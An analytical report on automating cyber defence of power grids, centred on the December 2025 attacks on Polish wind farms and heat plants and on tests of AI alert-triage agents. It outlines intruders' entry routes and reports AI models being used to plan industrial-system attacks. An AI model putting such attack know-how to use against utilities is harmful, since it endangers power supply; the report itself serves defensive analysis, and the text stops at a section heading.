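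The main evidence comes from two reports by CERT Polska, a national team that responds to computer security incidents. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026, covers the farms and the larger plant. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August, covers the smaller plant, which took more than three months to investigate.

### The wind and solar farms

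The intruders attacked the substations that connect the farms to the local distribution grid. Such substations usually have no staff on site. The intruders damaged the RTUs there, and the grid companies lost remote communication with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska says Poland's power system would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

After the attack, investigators found earlier signs that were easier to miss than the loss of contact with a substation. On 8 December, the intruders changed security settings on a computer that displayed one substation's status. Recovered logs also show network scans and login attempts on 25 December, four days before the attack, at every farm that used one manufacturer's RTUs.

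There was probably little time to respond once the destruction began. It was at least partly automated and proceeded through each site's devices in order of network address, so an alert about the first damaged device might have come too late to save the rest.

### The large plant

The larger plant supplies heat to almost half a million customers. On the morning of 29 December, the intruders used its central administration system to run a program that overwrites files on computers across the network. The plant's antivirus software did not recognise the program. ESET, which made the plant's endpoint software, says the group it suspects rarely uses destructive malware that security products already detect. Antivirus signatures for the group's malware would therefore seldom be ready before an attack.

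Endpoint software runs on individual computers, watches what programs do and can stop them. At this plant it used decoy files, which legitimate programs have no reason to change. When the destructive program began to alter them, the software stopped it, but by then the program had started on more than 100 machines. The intruders did not interrupt the heat supply.

The decoys work by a fixed rule that stops any program that changes one of them. But a program may do some damage before it triggers the rule. Suppose a computer holds 10,000 ordinary files and 10 decoys in random order, and a program overwrites them one by one. On average, it destroys 10,000/11, or about 909, ordinary files before it reaches a decoy. With 100 decoys, the average falls to about 99.

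Stopping the program did not remove the intruders. The files' creation times suggest they tried again with modified versions that afternoon. An attacker can forge those times, but they fit the sequence of events. ESET says its product appears to have interfered with all three versions it found. ESET has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the product, but CERT Polska independently confirms that the endpoint software blocked the attack. The intruders also overwrote parts of a server's disks by bypassing its normal operating system, where endpoint software would run.

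The plant's systems had recorded signs of an intrusion much earlier, starting with suspicious logins between March and May 2025. The endpoint software later flagged a probable attempt to steal passwords from a computer's memory, and in July the intruders copied the database of the plant's user accounts. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group returned at the end of the year, but considers the pattern consistent with one long operation.

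CERT Polska does not describe any response to the password-theft alert. This matters for premise 4 because detection was not the only difficulty. The software raised a serious alert months before the attack, and intruders were still able to work in the network in December. An advocate of automation could argue that the software should have isolated the affected computer immediately. That might have worked, provided the plant trusted the software enough to let it cut off computers after a single alert.

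An early response would also have been easier, because by December the intruders had administrator rights over the whole network. ESET warns that defence is extremely difficult at that point, since an intruder can do almost anything.

### The second plant

The smaller plant supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The intruders reached it from a wind farm through a private mobile-data network, which a distribution company used to communicate with remote sites. They entered the plant's control network on or soon after 18 December, scanned it on the 21st and connected to three controllers on the 25th.

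The intruders became active at about 5:30 on 29 December. At about 7:00 a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system stopped. The intruders had stopped the controllers and set passwords that kept staff from restarting them. At about 7:30 the operators began resetting the controllers and restoring their programs from backups. Their quick work kept the outage short, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

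The intruders stayed until about 10:10, so for more than two and a half hours the operators were restoring equipment on a network that an attacker could still use. CERT Polska does not report a second shutdown, but the operators could not rule one out.

Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant, and staff assumed that one of the contractors' engineers had made a mistake. The plant reported the stoppage to CERT Polska only for information. Analysts there knew about the farms and the larger plant, so they treated the stoppage as a possible attack, and their investigation confirmed that it was one.

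Resetting the controllers had deleted their logs. The intruders had also damaged the device they used to enter the plant, and CERT Polska's laboratory could recover nothing from it. The investigators had to work backwards from the stopped turbine, using network records and the mobile operator's logs. A router at the wind farm also helped, because its older software kept a record of logins even after the intruders reset the router.

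### Who or what did each job

The table covers the two plants, since CERT Polska says little about how the farms and grid companies responded.

| Job | Large plant | Second plant | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Endpoint software, when a program changed decoy files | Operators, when the turbine stopped | The scan at the second plant; suspicious logins at the large plant |
| Diagnosing | Endpoint software identified harmful behaviour; CERT analysts reconstructed the intrusion | Staff blamed a contractor; CERT analysts suspected an attack | The meaning of the earlier password-theft alert; the intruder's presence during recovery |
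| Deciding | A rule set in advance | Operators chose to restore the controllers at once | A way to save the controllers' logs first |
| Acting | Endpoint software stopped the program | Operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs | Removing the intruders before they could try anything else |

At the large plant, endpoint software did all four jobs for one event on more than 100 machines at once, which no team of analysts could have matched. This is evidence for premise 4, but the decision was unusually easy because hardly any legitimate program changes a decoy file, and stopping one by mistake on a workstation does little harm. The software did not have to decide whether a turbine could safely keep running or whether the control room could do without a substation.

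The second plant needed that kind of judgement, and its operators got part of it right. They didn't have to know why the controllers had stopped to see that the plant needed them running again. They had saved copies of the programs and knew how to load them. But they misdiagnosed the cause. Had they suspected an intruder, they could have tried to cut the plant's outside connections and copy the logs before resetting anything. That might have prolonged the outage in freezing weather, so it isn't clear that they should have waited.

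The clue that corrected the diagnosis came from outside the plant. Software that read only the plant's alarms would have left the same two possible explanations, and a contractor's mistake is usually the more likely one. A program that also received news of the other attacks could have linked the incident to them, as the CERT analysts did, but only if the plant had reported it. CERT Polska concludes that companies should report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* notes that the EU's cybersecurity law, NIS2, requires less.

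Better records might have settled the question within the plant. The intruders worked through a controller linked to the mobile network, and a log of network traffic would have shown that controller contacting the ones that stopped. An analyst or a program could have compared those connections with the work the contractors were supposed to be doing. Erik Hjelmvik's *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring* (Netresec, 2026) concludes that the plant apparently lacked adequate network monitoring. It recommends storing captured traffic on a system that cannot be reached from the control network, which would make it harder for an intruder to tamper with. The operators would then also not have had to choose between recovering quickly and preserving the evidence.

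### What a learned detector could plausibly have caught

CERT Polska did not test a learned detector on these attacks, so the judgements in the next table are inferences from how such detectors work. They assume that the company had installed one and was collecting the right data.

| Missed sign | Learned detector | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scan at the second plant, 21 December | Very likely, as one device suddenly contacted many others | List of permitted connections |
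| Connections to three controllers there, 25 December | Likely, if that device had not contacted them before | The same list |
| Commands that stopped the controllers, 29 December | Likely, if such commands were rare in the training data | Alert on stop commands outside maintenance periods |
| Scans at the farms, 25 December | Likely | List of permitted connections |
| Remote logins at the large plant | Uncertain, as the intruders mostly imitated staff | Alert on logins from anonymising networks |

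The second plant offers the best case for a learned detector. CERT Polska records at least five separate actions there before the day of the attack: two rounds of failed logins to the firewall, the scan, attempts to reach remote-desktop services and the connections on Christmas Day. If a detector had a 30% chance of catching each of these five actions, independently of the others, it would have had an 83% chance of raising at least one alert (1 − 0.7⁵). The first alert could have come several days before the turbine stopped, and even one at 5:30 on the morning of the attack would have given staff an hour and a half's warning.

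But fixed rules could have caught most of the same signs. Hjelmvik, whose company sells network-monitoring tools and training, says useful triggers for alerts include scans, new pairs of communicating devices, connections to decoy systems, and stop commands outside maintenance periods. A learned detector has an advantage where nobody has written down which devices may communicate. It might also have done better on the stop commands, because maintenance was under way on 29 December and a rule that allowed such commands during maintenance could have missed them.

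Staff would then have had to work out what caused either kind of alert. The scan took place on a Sunday, four days before Christmas. Staff who blamed a contractor for a stopped turbine might well have blamed one for odd network traffic too. A detector could have helped by identifying the device responsible, since a contractor would have little reason to scan the plant from a controller on the mobile network.

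A learned detector would have faced a harder task at the large plant. During the first period of activity, the intruders worked mostly in business hours. Later they connected through the same intermediate computers and remote-desktop service as staff, and used tools built into Windows. However, most of the machines whose files they opened in the spring had "scada" in their names, and a detector that had learned which machines each account normally uses might have flagged that. It would have needed a baseline from before March 2025, because the intruders may already have been logging in by then.

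It is unclear who would read the farms' alerts, since false alarms from 30 unstaffed substations would quickly add up. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* points out that such sites often have tight budgets and fall below the thresholds for security regulation. Dragos, which helped respond to the attack, also notes that many sites have the same configuration, which lets an attacker repeat one method across them. That similarity could also help a central monitoring team. A scan at one farm on Christmas Day might mean little, but the same scan at several farms would be hard to explain as an accident. The farms' owners would have to share their alerts for the team to see the pattern.

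### Openings that basic security would have closed

At the farms and the large plant, the intruders could log in to internet-facing VPNs without a second proof of identity. Many devices at the farms still had their default passwords, as did the controller the intruders used to enter the second plant. Any device on the mobile-data network could contact any other, although the distribution company could have restricted this. These weaknesses can be fixed without AI, and the fixes don't create alerts that someone has to check.

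At some farms, someone had changed the passwords on the computers that displayed the substation's status, so they differed from the rest. The intruders tried and failed to get into these computers, which were not damaged. The second plant's firewall also withstood two rounds of login attempts, but the intruders were already inside the network by then and turned to other devices.

Basic security measures would not have blocked every way in. Some of the farms' VPN devices had at times contained flaws that could let an attacker run commands on them remotely, and requiring a second proof of identity might not have stopped an attacker who used those flaws. The intruders also logged in repeatedly to the wind farm's mobile router, even though its default password had been changed, and CERT Polska could not establish how. Its advice to companies that use such networks includes monitoring the traffic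 that enters their control systems for anything that differs from what each connection is supposed to carry.

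## Whether AI can take over diagnosis and response

The fourth premise also has to hold in cases like the second Polish plant, where staff had to work out why a turbine had stopped and decide what to do. Developers now offer AI agents for this kind of work, which are programs in which a language model decides which records to search, reads the results and chooses the next step. How much of this work a utility should leave to an agent depends on the task and the consequences of a mistake.

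### From offering information to acting alone

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, which roughly match noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting. A designer can automate each function to a different degree:

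| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2–4 | Offers options, narrows them down or suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves |
| 6 | Gives a person limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs a person |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs a person only if asked or if it decides to |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores people |

For the breaker that opened at three in the morning, a utility might let software collect the relay's records and the engineer's login history without approval. The software could suggest a stolen password as the most likely cause (level 4) and block the account once an analyst approves (level 5), while the control room would still operate the breaker itself (level 1). A product that its vendor calls autonomous may also mix levels. D3 Security's software needs approval for every fix (level 5) but closes most cases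 as harmless on its own (level 7 or higher).

Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes people's work as well as replacing parts of it. An analyst who used to investigate alerts may now have to check an agent's conclusions, and the system's rating on a scale of automation is a poor guide to how well the analyst will do that. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a debate among researchers who study how people use automation, agree that models based on such scales may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. A utility therefore has to test its staff and the software together.

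### The argument from speed

The best argument for level 7 and above is that people may be too slow. Georgios Fragkos, who leads a grid-security project at Sandia National Laboratories, says in Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on* that a utility attacked by ten AI agents would need something that can examine all the data very fast.

Recent tests suggest that AI can already do much of an attacker's preparation. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that the security company Frenos tested ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems. The models received information about possible targets and had to plan the steps to a set objective. Three succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that the researchers considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign model with downloadable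 weights reached 36.2%, and the best US one 5.2%. Frenos' technology chief, Harry Thomas, says that better supporting software could have raised the scores.

Frenos sells security products, so it benefits from alarm about such attacks. It also withheld the models' names, which makes the results hard for others to check. The 2,520 attempts at a complete plan tested only planning, and an attacker would still have to get into a network and carry out the plan.

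Some attackers already use AI in real intrusions. ProcessOnline's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026) describes a large-scale compromise of Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, in which an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of the attack. Dragos, which helped investigate, says the attacker used commercial AI tools to identify and target an operational technology (OT) environment.

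Speed matters most at the end of an attack, as in the partly automated destruction at the Polish wind and solar farms, but most of an intrusion is much slower. SANS, discussing Dragos' review of 2025, notes that attackers' intent often precedes their action by months. Ransomware groups spend an average of 42 days inside OT environments, according to Dragos figures in SecurityBrief US. A utility that detects such an intrusion on day 20 has time to consult people before responding.

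A faster response does not help against an intruder nobody has noticed, and AI could help attackers avoid notice by working more slowly. Thomas expects it to let them map a network quietly, without the time limits of a human hacker. Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin told reporters that AI agents can already explore a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily triggering alerts.

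Staff shortages may be a stronger reason to automate. Sabin notes that many operators of critical services lack staff and money. If a wind farm has nobody to read its alerts, even an agent that misses many attacks could be an improvement, as long as its mistakes do little harm.

### How well AI agents sort alerts

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the first job in a security operations centre, deciding whether to close an alert or pass it to an analyst. They replayed four days of records from an office-type network, including a staged attack, through ordinary monitoring software. Each agent received one alert at a time and could search the surrounding records. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack.

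The researchers first tried five common ways of organising an agent, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They then built a system of their own, called AIDA. The table shows four of the common designs and AIDA, with counts derived from the published scores:

| How the agent worked | Attack alerts closed, of 225 | Harmless alerts passed on, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|
| One short investigation | 91 | 1 |
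| Majority vote of three investigations | 122 | 3 |
| Investigation, then a review of its own decision | 115 | 65 |
| Investigation, then checking questions that it wrote and answered | 158 | 69 |
| AIDA: separate agents propose, challenge and judge | 7 | 12 |

Agents built on the common designs often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong, though it may only mean that the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. In one design, the agent used each result to choose its next search. It closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, and 30.3% when at least one did.

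Extra computation did not solve this. The short investigation used about 5,000 tokens (pieces of text) per alert, while the version with checking questions used about 33,000 and did worst. When an agent reviewed its own decisions, it corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct decisions into errors, mostly without finding any new records.

In AIDA, one agent plans the searches and reaches a conclusion. Another, which cannot see the planner's reasoning, looks for contradictions and missing evidence. A judge then decides between them and can order more searches. The judge needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on, because people might never look at a closed alert again. AIDA reached an F1 score of 0.952 with Qwen3.5 9B, a downloadable model small enough for a utility to run on its own computers.

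But a simple program without a language model would have beaten AIDA on these alerts. Two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a program that passed on every alert from those rules and closed the rest would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Nobody could have known this beforehand, and AIDA's agents did not have that information. Still, most of this attack was noisy scanning that stood out from normal activity. Only two alerts involved an intruder gaining higher privileges, which is closer to what the Kyiv intruders did. Tsegai and colleagues also designed AIDA after studying errors on these same alerts, so its score on unfamiliar ones may be lower.

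They did not give the alerts to human analysts. In the test by Moosmann and colleagues, security centre employees judged 83% of alarms correctly, but they saw different alarms, so comparing the two results cannot show whether people or agents are better. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models, which may not make the same mistakes.

If AIDA's error rates did carry over to a power grid, the benefit would be large. For the detector with one real alert in 277, AIDA would pass on about 152 of every 10,000 alerts, leaving analysts 98% fewer to read. Of those 152, 35 would be real, or almost a quarter. AIDA would close the other 9,848 or so alerts, including one real attack.

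Evidence from working security centres mostly concerns AI as an assistant. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes a ten-month study of one organisation, where 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, or about seven per analyst a month. The most common use, at 31%, was to understand a command. Analysts mainly used the model to make sense of data, not to make high-stakes decisions, and the study did not measure whether its answers improved their investigations. But *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes its own team of triage agents, notes that companies such as Radiant Security and Dropzone AI advertise agents that carry out entire investigations much faster than before.

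A better agent cannot make up for missing records. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, covering Dragos' findings, states that fewer than 10% of OT networks have network monitoring. In 2025, 30% of the cases Dragos responded to began with a hunch that something was wrong, and in most of them nobody had recorded the data that could have confirmed an attack. An agent at the second Polish plant would also have lacked records after the operators reset the controllers.

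### What utilities and governments have tried

State Grid of China has piloted a system that acts as well as advises. According to ChinaTechNews' *State Grid Tech Arm Deploys AI-Driven Cyber Defense System* (2026), language models filter tens of thousands of security alerts a day and reconstruct attacks, cutting the average investigation from about an hour to ten minutes. The system also writes and applies firewall rules itself, which determine who may connect to what. The company claims this reduces manual firewall work by 90%.

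These claims come without error rates. In the demonstration that ChinaTechNews describes most fully, the system built a mock network and found nearly 50 known flaws in it within ten minutes, a job that used to take a senior engineer a week. The demonstration did not test how the system responds to an intruder. The firewall function is also risky because it removes access rules that look redundant. It could remove the rule that allows a connection to a backup control centre, which may carry no traffic for a year but is essential if the main centre fails.

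Fragkos's C2E2 project at Sandia, funded by the US Energy Department, automates earlier steps. Its language model turns descriptions of the grid, network data and physical measurements into a clean dataset. A separate machine-learning model then detects and locates threats, and security operators at the utility would take over from there. Automating the data preparation cut the time it takes from two months to a couple of hours and raised accuracy from 85% to 95%.

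The Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) describes C2E2 as already enabling utility operators to detect threats. But according to Sandia Lab News, Fragkos has not yet tested it with a utility and first wants to study hallucinations, in which the language model makes up data. A hallucination could hide a real attack or make it look like one is happening when it isn't.

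Another Sandia detector, the neural network that runs on inexpensive single-board computers, is further along in testing. R&D World reports that Sandia is testing it at the utility PNM's Prosperity solar facility, after trials that combined simulation with real hardware. This detector also leaves the response to people.

Research on automated response is at an earlier stage. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* lists four projects funded by the Department of Energy. One, CyPhyAI, is meant to select, coordinate and carry out "autonomous and/or recommended response actions", which covers everything from level 4 to level 10. Another, CALYPSO, keeps a person in the loop and shows how confident the software is, while STAISYS builds test environments in which researchers can attack AI systems. The department's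 *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* describes the programme that funds these projects in more cautious terms. It lists "incident response decision support" among the aims, which leaves the decision to a person.

The Department of Energy has also begun to test AI before utilities rely on it. Its *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced a facility called Mjölnir that evaluates models for energy operations, planning and grid management.

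### How a wrong response can cause an outage

Suppose two lines each carry 50 megawatts to a town and have a limit of 80. Software flags an intruder in control of the equipment on one line and opens that line's breaker. All 100 megawatts shift to the other line, whose relay disconnects it to prevent damage, and the town loses power. The software has then caused the kind of harm an intruder could cause, whether or not there was one.

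Milder actions can also do harm. Cutting a substation's data link stops operators from monitoring it, and blocking an engineer's account during a storm delays repairs. Sabin points out that unexpected traffic or commands can disturb industrial systems even when an attack fails, and the same applies to scans and commands from a defender's own software.

An attacker who knows how the software responds can also trigger it on purpose. By forging signs of an intrusion at ten substations, they might get it to disconnect all ten without breaking into any of the equipment there. Analysts can be fooled this way too, but if they have to call the control room before each disconnection, someone will probably ask why so many substations need to be disconnected at once.

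### When acting alone is worth the risk

A simple rule shows how sure the software should be before it acts. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, *F* the cost of acting when there is no attack, and *A* the loss that acting avoids when there is one. Acting gains *A* with probability *p* and costs *F* with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it is better than doing nothing only if

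$$pA > (1-p)F \quad\text{or, rearranged,}\quad p > \frac{F}{A+F}$$

With *F* = 1 and *A* = 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. If only one alert in 277 is real, *p* is about 0.4%, and acting on every alert would do more harm than good, even though each correct action gains 20 times as much as a mistaken one loses. Out of 10,000 alerts, the software would gain 20 × 36 = 720 from the real attacks and lose 9,964 on the false alerts.

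The threshold depends heavily on the action. The costs below are invented, but their order is realistic:

| Action | *F* | *A* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save extra network traffic for investigators | 0.01 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Disconnect a contractor's remote session | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Cut a substation's data link | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Open a breaker on a line that feeds a town | 200 | 20 | 91% |

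This rule compares acting with doing nothing, but a utility can also ask a person. Suppose that asking costs *C*, that the person always judges correctly, and that the delay reduces the avoidable loss from *A* to *B*. The average gain from asking is then *pB* − *C*, and the software should act without asking only if

$$p > \frac{F-C}{F+A-B}$$

Take *F* = 1, *A* = 20 and *C* = 0.1. If the intruder works slowly and the delay does little harm, so that *B* = 18, the threshold rises from 4.8% to 30%. If the attack is fast and *B* = 5, the threshold is 5.6%. The speed argument therefore holds only for attacks in which a few minutes make a large difference. In the AIDA example, almost a quarter of the alerts AIDA passed on were real. That would justify disconnecting a contractor's session automatically during a fast attack, but during a slow one, calling an analyst would be better. Analysts also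 make mistakes, which makes asking them less valuable and lowers the threshold somewhat.

Closing an alert without human review is easier to justify. With *C* = 0.1 and *B* = 18, a review is worthwhile only if at least 0.6% of the alerts are real (0.1/18). Of the alerts that AIDA would close in the example, about one in 9,000 is real. But even with such a low average, the agent may consistently miss a particular type of attack. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, all five common designs closed the same 26 attack alerts, 20 of them from one type of scan. An intruder who found such a weakness could use it repeatedly. Checking a random sample of closed alerts would rarely reveal it when so few are real, so a utility should also insert recorded attacks into the alert stream and check whether the agent passes them on.

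None of these numbers is easy to get for a real grid. Successful attacks are so rare that nobody knows *p* precisely, and an agent's stated confidence is not the same as *p*. *F* changes from hour to hour. For example, opening a breaker may be harmless at night but cause a blackout on a hot afternoon when a neighbouring line is out for repair. Control-room operators know about that repair, but security software may not have that information.

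### Why relays can act alone

A protective relay acts at level 7 or higher, disconnecting a faulty line within milliseconds without an operator's approval. Advocates of automated response can reasonably ask why a machine-learning responder should not do the same.

The rule partly explains why a relay can act without asking an operator. A relay measures physical quantities, and a current many times the normal level almost always means a fault, so *p* is close to 1. The fault can destroy equipment before an operator could read an alarm, so asking is useless. A mistaken trip usually does little harm, because engineers plan transmission grids to withstand the loss of a single line.

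Engineers can also test a relay by choosing its settings, feeding it test currents and checking that it trips only when it should. Its behaviour then stays the same until someone changes the settings, and it opens only the breakers around its own equipment. A learned responder has to infer a person's intentions from records that the person may have falsified. It has too many possible inputs to test them all, and retraining can change its decisions. A single program may also have access to hundreds of substations, so one error could affect all of them at once.

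The endpoint software at the large Polish plant had a rule about decoy files that engineers could test in advance, as they can test a relay.

Relays themselves may eventually include learned components. Sandia Lab News lists one project on AI-driven protection that should detect faults faster, and another that trains AI agents to decide which customers to disconnect in an emergency. Engineers can keep some of a relay's advantages by putting fixed limits around such a component. For example, they could let a model choose which connection to block, but allow it to block only one substation an hour, for ten minutes at most, and never while a neighbouring line is out of service. Engineers can test these limits even though they cannot test every decision the model might make. The worst mistake would then leave the control room without a view of one substation for ten minutes.

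### Which actions to automate now

The evidence supports automating actions that are cheap to reverse or that do not touch the grid:

| Action | Who should decide | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copy logs, save traffic, look up planned maintenance | Software | Saves evidence without affecting the grid |
| Group and rank alerts, suggest a cause | Software | An analyst can check the result |
| Close alerts from office computers | Software, with regular tests | Agents do well on similar data |
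| Close alerts from the control network | Analyst | Published tests of agents use office data |
| Stop a program that alters decoy files on a workstation | Software, under a fixed rule | Legitimate programs hardly ever do this |
| Disconnect a remote session to a machine that controls no equipment | Software, for a limited time | Staff can reconnect |
| Delete firewall rules on the control network | Engineer | A rarely used connection may be vital |
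| Block an operator's account or cut a substation's data link | Analyst and control-room operator together | The control room may lose sight of the substation or be unable to control it |
| Open a breaker or change relay settings because of a suspected intrusion | Control-room operator | A mistake can cause an outage |

CISA and its partner agencies advise keeping a human in the loop, which leads to much the same division. But someone has to be available. If a utility reserves a decision for an analyst but employs none at night, the decision waits until morning. The utility could share an on-call analyst with other companies, or use level 6 for reversible actions, so that the software acts if nobody objects within a few minutes. People who rarely make such decisions may also lose the skill to make them.

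A utility can move an action to a higher level after testing it. During a trial period, the software records what it would have done without acting, and engineers compare those records with what staff decided. To show with 95% confidence that the software would act wrongly on fewer than one in 1,000 harmless alerts, the utility needs about 3,000 such alerts without a mistake. At six alerts per eight-hour shift, that takes about five and a half months. The trial will probably include few or no real attacks, so the utility has to stage some to find out whether the software would have stopped them.

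## Dependence on automated monitoring, and who answers for it

The fifth premise of the argument for AI is that the grid is no worse off when the automation fails. This holds for a utility that had nobody watching its control network before it bought a detector, because a failure only leaves the network unwatched again. It may not hold for a utility that has moved its analysts to other work, or whose staff no longer know how to monitor the network themselves. A detector can also fail without anyone noticing, or crash the computers it is supposed to protect.

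### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of lost skills and argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to monitor the automation and take over when it cannot handle a situation.

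An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills they no longer practise, usually when something unusual has happened and the work is harder than normal. Bainbridge points out that the first people to supervise an automated plant often learned their skills by running it by hand, but their successors will never have that experience.

People cannot concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, so designers add an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. If a computer decides faster than a person or uses more data, the person cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results look reasonable. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at intervening.

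Agents that sort security alerts could reduce how much a utility's new analysts learn on the job. If AIDA's error rates were the same on a power grid, an analyst who would have examined 5,000 alerts in their first year would see only 76. About 18 of those would be real attacks, nearly as many as among the 5,000, so the analyst would lose little practice with attacks. But they would see very few of the harmless but unusual events that teach people what is normal on a network.

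### Complacency

Complacency means checking an automated system too rarely and so missing its failures. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), 24 people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while software watched the engine gauges. When the software's reliability stayed constant, people caught about 33% of its failures. When its reliability kept changing, they caught about 82%. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures, so the others probably missed failures because of how they divided their attention, not because they couldn't see them.

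Complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and affects experts as well as novices, according to research reviewed in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. In one reviewed study, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

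Explaining software's advice may not stop people from relying on it too much. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports an experiment with about 190 people who received advice from software. They accepted correct advice 93% of the time when the software was highly reliable and 88% when it was less reliable. Reliability had no significant overall effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. But among people who got the fuller explanations, those with the more reliable software rejected wrong advice less often, by 0.43 standard deviations.

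Boredom may do harm whether or not people trust the machine. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested the hypothesis that people's minds wander more when automation is more reliable, using 16 volunteers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. Mind wandering did not depend on reliability, although it did affect how engaged people were with the task. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of reliability.

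### Loss of skill

Some skills last longer than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off the automation in stages. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

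If the same is true in a power grid, control-room operators might still be able to switch a breaker by hand after years of automation, but analysts might struggle to work out from raw logs what an intruder had done. AI agents are meant to take over that analysis.

AI assistance may erode skill within months. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, some before and some after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, so the drop was not due to beginners failing to learn. But the study did not assign patients at random, and a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop.

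People who learn with AI may also learn less. In a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), 52 software developers used an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. The test came soon after a short task, so it didn't measure effects over a career.

None of these experiments involved security analysts or grid operators. Together they suggest that skill loss is a likely risk, but a utility would have to test its own staff to find out how quickly they would get worse.

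### Ohio, August 2003: an alarm system that failed silently

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in the area served by FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and involved neither an attack nor AI. The US–Canadian task force that investigated it found that the failure of FirstEnergy's alarm software was an important part of the cause.

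The software stopped producing alarms at 14:14. The operators' screens did not show that it had failed, and a screen without new alarms looks the same as it does when there are no problems to report. The server that ran the software failed at 14:41, and its backup failed 13 minutes later. The company's computer staff received an automatic message about the server but did not tell the control room. They restarted the server at 15:08 without asking the operators whether alarms were working again.

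Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major transmission lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Other companies phoned the control room about problems that its operators could not see in their own alarm records. At 15:42, an operator told the computer staff that the system seemed to have stopped updating, citing those calls as a reason. A fourth major line disconnected at about 16:06, and the failure spread across the region within minutes.

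The task force found that disconnecting customers using 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed might have prevented the wider blackout. The operators did not do this because they did not understand how bad the situation was. Line readings were still reaching the control room, but the operators were used to relying on alarms to know where to look.

If a separate system had sent a test alarm every hour, on the hour, and checked that it appeared, staff would have learned of the failure at 15:00, five minutes before the first of the three lines disconnected. The same kind of test can reveal that a detector has stopped.

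### July 2024: a security update that stopped the computers

On 19 July 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its endpoint software on Windows computers. The update made the software look for a 21st value in a list of only 20, so it read memory past the end of the list and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million computers, including many at airlines and hospitals.

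CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not help computers that had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, so someone had to repair them one at a time, often in person. Companies with few IT staff, or with staff far away, had to wait longer. The software CrowdStrike used to check updates before release also contained an error.

How much a detector crash harms a utility depends on where the detector runs. NERC, which writes mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid, notes in its *Technical Rationale* (2025) that many network-monitoring products only listen to traffic, which nearly eliminates the risk of disturbing operational systems. If such a product crashes, the utility loses its view of intruders but can still run its substations, whereas endpoint software that crashes the SCADA server leaves the control room unable to see the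 state of the grid.

Releasing updates in stages limits the damage from a faulty one. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1% of the affected computers and stopped when they crashed, 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. However, staging makes the other computers wait longer for protection against new attacks. A utility could accept that delay on computers that control equipment, and keep a spare control server that never receives an update on the same day as the main one.

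### One detector at many utilities

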